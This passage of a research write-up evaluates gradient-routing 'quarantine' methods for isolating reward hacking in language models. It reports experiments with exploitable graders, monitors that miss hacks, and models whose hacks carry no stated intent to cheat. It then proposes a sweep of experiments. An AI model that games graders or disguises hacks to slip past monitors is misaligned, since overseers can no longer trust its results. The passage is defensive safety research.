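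The slowdown is clearer in pretraining, because the data withheld from the kept parameters is also useful for learning language. In the sweep by Roland and colleagues described earlier, the core's compute ratio was 0.90 when text on removable topics never updated it, compared with 0.97 when it always did. The four removable topics made up about 8% of the 48 in the dataset, so the loss is close to what one would expect from withholding that much text.

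Letting text on the deleted topics update the core more often also weakened the removal. After deletion and a short round of fine-tuning on those topics, the model's ratio on them was 0.78 when their text had never updated the core and 0.97 when it always had. Changing the module's size would not remove this conflict, because it depends on which text may update the core.

The conflict should be milder for reward hacking, because a flagged attempt that replaces the test with one that always passes contains little that the kept parameters need to learn. More capability would be lost in tasks where flagged attempts also complete most of the actual task, as in the toy environments with padding words.

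How a developer groups training data can matter more than either setting. Large training runs often add up gradients from several small batches before each update. In a 200-million-parameter test, Roland and colleagues compared using the same routing rule for every small batch in an update with mixing rules within an update while keeping their gradients separate. Mixing raised GRAM's compute ratio from 0.75 to 1.11 on retained subjects and from 0.94 to 0.99 on core text, with almost no change on deleted subjects.

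An ordinary model without modules also did worse without mixing, scoring 0.76 on the specialised subjects and 0.95 on core text. Each version had only one run, but the gap on retained subjects is large. A developer who sees poor task performance could easily blame the size of the quarantine when the problem is with the batches.

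## How to test whether a quarantine is large enough and well placed

A developer comparing quarantine sizes most needs to count the unflagged hacks but cannot see them. Ward and colleagues showed how misleading the remaining evidence can be. They ranked their Countdown-Code models by a score that a developer could compute without knowing about the unflagged hacks:

$$\text{score}=\text{average reward}-2\times\text{flagged hack rate}.$$

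The top-scoring baseline was the penalised model mentioned earlier, which hacked on 28% of attempts.

The average reward equals the honest solution rate plus the unflagged hack rate minus the flagged hack rate, so an unflagged hack counts as much as an honest solution. Suppose one quarantine leaves a deployed model with 75% honest solutions and 2% unflagged hacks, while another leaves it with 65% and 20%. With no flagged hacks, they score 77% and 85%, and a developer choosing by average reward would pick the worse quarantine. Tuning width, rank or layers on this score would favour quarantines that let hacks through.

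Tasks that make hacking impossible, such as the clean version of Countdown, measure honest skill but can't show whether the model would hack if it could. Four other tests give some evidence about that.

### Running each branch alone

Ward and colleagues also ran their Qwen3-8B model with the quarantine on and the kept branch off. They compared this with the deployed configuration and concluded that all the hacking had ended up in the quarantine.

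Testing the quarantine alone is useful because a low hack rate after deletion can be misleading. Suppose that the base model's log-odds of hacking are −4, a rate of 1.8%, and that the quarantine and the kept branch each add 2. The full model then hacks on 50% of attempts, and the deployed model, with the quarantine deleted, hacks on 12%. The kept branch still holds half of what the model learned about hacking. Running the model with only the quarantine also gives 12%, whereas it would give 50% if the quarantine held everything.

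| Kept branch alone | Quarantine alone | Both active | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely hacks | Often hacks | Often hacks | The quarantine holds the hack |
| Often hacks | Rarely hacks | Often hacks | The kept branch holds it |
| Sometimes hacks | Sometimes hacks | Often hacks | The branches share it |
| Rarely hacks | Rarely hacks | Rarely hacks | The model never learned it |

If a quarantine solves many more problems than the base model does on clean tasks, it has learned some of the honest skill. Deleting it may still reduce performance only slightly if the kept branch learned the same skill.

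The test has two weaknesses. It counts only hacks that someone can recognise, so it is best combined with the next test. Also, GRAFT never trains the quarantine without the kept branch, so a low hack rate for the quarantine alone might only mean that the quarantine works badly when run without the branch it was trained with.

### Hiding a known hack from the monitor

A developer who can detect several kinds of hack can hide one of them from the monitor during a test run and count it afterwards. If $h$ is the hidden hack's rate, the share that survives deletion is

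$$\frac{h_{\text{deployed}}-h_{\text{base}}}{h_{\text{full}}-h_{\text{base}}}.$$

In *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* (2026), the blog post on oppositely initialised adapters described earlier, no monitor flagged any hacks, and about 37% of the hacking survived when the researcher reset the quarantine. This share should be compared with the share in an unrouted run, because it can be low even when the kept branch holds half of the change. In the log-odds example above, it would be only 21%.

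The test is uninformative if the full model rarely uses the hidden hack, as in Countdown-Code, because the denominator is then close to zero.

Giving each problem its own loophole would avoid this. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and a secure grading program that checks whether a solution works. In a later version, EleutherAI paired each exploit with a grader vulnerable only to that exploit. A flagged hack therefore can't earn reward on a problem reserved for the hidden hack.

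The test also needs a model that readily learns to hack. EleutherAI tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found that Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b reliably learned to hack in varied coding environments, and that the hacking carried over to environments with a different structure.

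A hack that nobody has thought of may resemble the flagged hacks less than any hidden one does. Hiding each kind of hack in turn, and then whole families of similar hacks, would make the test harder. Randomly lowering the monitor's recall is a much easier test to pass.

### Asking the model to hack

A prompt that asks for hacks can bring out behaviour that the deployed model seldom shows. Ward and colleagues used such a prompt in their Qwen3-32B imitation experiment. The experiment's recorded sessions came from Terminal Wrench, a collection of 331 programming tasks whose graders have exploitable flaws. The researchers trained on 232 of the tasks and tested on the other 99.

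The researchers labelled only a random 20% of the sessions that contained hacks, so about 44% of the unlabelled sessions still contained hacks. They then prompted each trained model to act as a security tester and pass each task's checks without doing the intended work. Another language model judged which attempts were hacks.

| Training | Hack rate when asked to hack |
|---|---|
| GRAFT, quarantine deleted | 0% |
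| None | about 30% |
| Imitation with every hack removed (oracle filtering) | about 30% |
| Two branches without routing, one deleted | about 80% |

GRAFT solved about as many tasks honestly as oracle filtering did. Without the prompt, the differences between methods were unclear because most hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks.

The gap between 0% and 80% is strong evidence that routing mattered in these runs. But each model attempted each task only once under the prompt, so the model with no hacks in 99 attempts could still have a true hack rate of up to about 3%. Each method was also run with only one seed, so another run could turn out differently.

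GRAFT also hacked less than the untrained model, which is odd because a quarantine that only caught every hack would leave the rate near 30%. Perhaps the quarantine made hacks more likely in all sessions, and the kept branch learned to counteract it in the honest ones. That counteracting effect would remain after the quarantine was deleted and could mask a small leak. Nobody has tested this explanation.

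EleutherAI's results may explain why the prompt made such a difference. EleutherAI fine-tuned the same model, Qwen3-32B, on 13 kinds of exploit and tested it on 13 others. The model found about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look for them but exploited fewer than 5% when not asked. GPT-OSS 20B also found about 35% when asked, but it exploited about 25% when not asked. A low unprompted hack rate in Qwen3-32B is therefore weak evidence that a quarantine works.

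Prompting can miss hacks that don't begin with a plan to cheat. EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on exploits and searched its reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, the reasoning for 62.5% of 56 successful exploits contained no such word, compared with 16.7% of 192 at a later checkpoint. EleutherAI also started the model's reasoning with text about exploiting the problem and used the results to estimate how often it would hack unaided. Early in training, these estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude.

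A model could refuse every request to cheat and still produce hacks that look accidental. A monitor that searches for stated intentions to cheat would also miss these hacks early in training, when the quarantine's size probably matters most.

### Retraining on the unwanted data

If deleting the quarantine only hid what the model had learned, a little retraining should bring it back. The best evidence for this test comes from removing knowledge in pretraining.

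Shilov and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia models on equal amounts of biology and other text. They counted the steps until each model predicted biology as well as an ordinary model did. For comparison, they included RMU, an unlearning method applied to a finished model.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
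| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |

SGTM was slightly worse than the filtered models on general text, and a generally weaker model might relearn slowly for that reason alone. The researchers therefore repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training, when they were about as good as SGTM on general text. SGTM then needed about as many steps to relearn as the model trained on weakly filtered data. SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge was only superficially removed.

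Roland and colleagues fixed the amount of retraining instead. In their children's-story experiment, they fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 stories from each deleted topic. GRAM's compute ratio on those topics rose from 0.77 to 0.86, and filtering's rose from 0.78 to 0.87. The ratio for MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible, rose from 0.84 to 0.98. Roland and colleagues note that more retraining should recover more performance, even in filtered models.

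These tests clearly distinguish deleting a quarantine from unlearning after training. But neither comparison varied the quarantine's size, so they don't show whether relearning speed would reveal a quarantine that is slightly too small.

For reward hacking, a developer could attach a fresh adapter to the deployed model, restart reinforcement learning without a monitor, and count the steps until hacking passed 10%. The result should be compared with that of a model trained on the same problems without a loophole, like the baseline in *Steering RL Training*. The two models should have similar clean solve rates, since a model that solves more problems gains less from hacking. Ward and colleagues do not report such a test.

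Simple hacks may make the result hard to interpret. Qwen3-4B found its loophole quickly the first time, and how soon a model finds a loophole depends partly on luck. Training both models to imitate a few recorded hacks would make luck matter less.

### A proposed sweep

The following design is an original proposal that nobody has run. It varies the quarantine's width, the kept branch's width, the layers covered and the monitor's recall, and separates their effects.

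The toy environments from the GRAFT experiments are a good place to start, because unflagged hacks kept appearing in some of them and the runs take little compute. The sweep should include the addition task with its flagged and unflagged hacks swapped, where GRAFT failed. If wider quarantines also fail there, increasing their size does not solve the problem.

#### Widths and ranks

Nine combinations of widths are enough for four comparisons. Each pair gives the quarantine's neurons per layer, then the kept branch's.

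| What changes | Widths | Starting gradient factors |
|---|---|---|
| Both branches, at a fixed ratio | 4/4, 16/16, 64/64 | 2, 2, 2 |
| The ratio, at a fixed total | 8/24, 16/16, 24/8 | 4, 2, 1.33 |
| The quarantine only | 4/16, 16/16, 64/16 | 5, 2, 1.25 |
| The kept branch only | 16/4, 16/16, 16/64 | 1.25, 2, 5 |

The first two rows help distinguish between the explanations for GRAFT's success. If absorption is the main reason for it, the ratio should matter more than the absolute size. Neither should matter much above a minimum size if the main reason is preempted exploration.

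The factors are based on the assumption that all neurons respond equally to a hack, so the experimenter should re-estimate the factors during training and check that flagged hacks spread about as fast as they do without routing.

A sweep of ranks should match parameter counts in the same way. In Qwen3-8B, ranks of 4, 16 and 64 on all three feed-forward matrices add as many parameters as widths of 16, 64 and 256.

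#### Layers

SmolLM2-135M has 30 layers, which allows three kinds of layout with 480 neurons in each branch:

- **Spread out:** 16 quarantine neurons and 16 kept neurons in every layer.
- **Concentrated quarantine:** 48 quarantine neurons in each of ten layers, with 16 kept neurons in every layer.
- **Both concentrated:** 48 quarantine neurons and 48 kept neurons in the same ten layers.

The experimenter would test each concentrated layout in early, middle and late layers. Only the concentrated quarantine fails to cover every layer where kept parameters can learn. If it lets hacks through and the other two do not, the uncovered layers are the likely cause.

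#### Monitors, controls and seeds

Each layout needs three monitors. One flags every hack, one flags a random quarter of them, and one misses a single kind completely.

Each layout also needs a control trained without routing, with the same branch deleted afterwards. Deleting a wide quarantine removes more of everything the model learned, and this control shows how much of the drop in hacking comes from that general loss. A second control shuffles the monitor's flags among the attempts. In *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a control "vampire" direction worked as well as the real one, which exposed a flawed set-up. Shuffled flags could expose a similar flaw here if they reduce hacking as much as the real flags do.

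The anchor prompts should offer no reward for hacking, but they should not penalise it either, because a penalty would directly train away the leaks that the sweep is meant to measure. A run on the anchors alone would show how much of the task they teach.

Three seeds are too few to test a layout. In *Steering RL Training*, one of three runs learned to hack despite a penalty from a 90% accurate monitor. If a layout fails in a third of runs, a test with three seeds has a 30% chance of showing no failures, while a test with eight has a 4% chance. The results should include the number of failed runs as well as the average hack rate.

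With eight seeds, the 15 layouts need 480 runs per environment, plus a few more for the smaller controls. Ward and colleagues report 1 to 2.5 hours per toy run, with six runs sharing one H200 GPU. At that speed, the 480 runs would take roughly 80 to 200 GPU-hours.

#### Reading the results

The experimenter should measure every configuration throughout training, because anchor updates can remove a leak before the end.

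| Result | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The full model rarely uses flagged hacks, but does with a wider quarantine | Too little capacity |
| Hidden hacks survive deletion when both branches are narrow, but not when both are wide | Too little capacity |
| Beyond some width, surviving hacks stop falling but the clean solve rate after deletion keeps falling | Too much capacity |
| Hacks survive with a concentrated quarantine, but not with the same number of neurons spread out | Wrong placement |
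| Hidden hacks survive at every width and in every layout | Features that don't generalise |
| The full model never learns the hidden hack | No conclusion about absorption |

Some of these results have other possible causes. A gradient factor that is too low can also keep the full model from using flagged hacks, so the experimenter should rule that out before widening the quarantine. A falling clean solve rate suggests too much capacity only if the quarantine has learned the skill. If brief retraining on clean tasks recovers most of the loss, the kept branch had probably come to depend on the quarantine instead. The best confirmation of wrong placement is that the leak disappears when the kept branch is confined to the same ten layers.

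The toy hacks may be too simple to show how small a quarantine can be, since even four neurons per layer might be enough to add "indeed" to an answer. A second stage could use EleutherAI's coding problems and a larger model, and vary how many kinds of exploit the training problems allow. If the smallest adequate quarantine grows with the number of exploits, it is probably storing each one separately. If its size stays about the same, it is probably storing something more general about exploiting graders, and a small quarantine could hold hacks that nobody anticipated.
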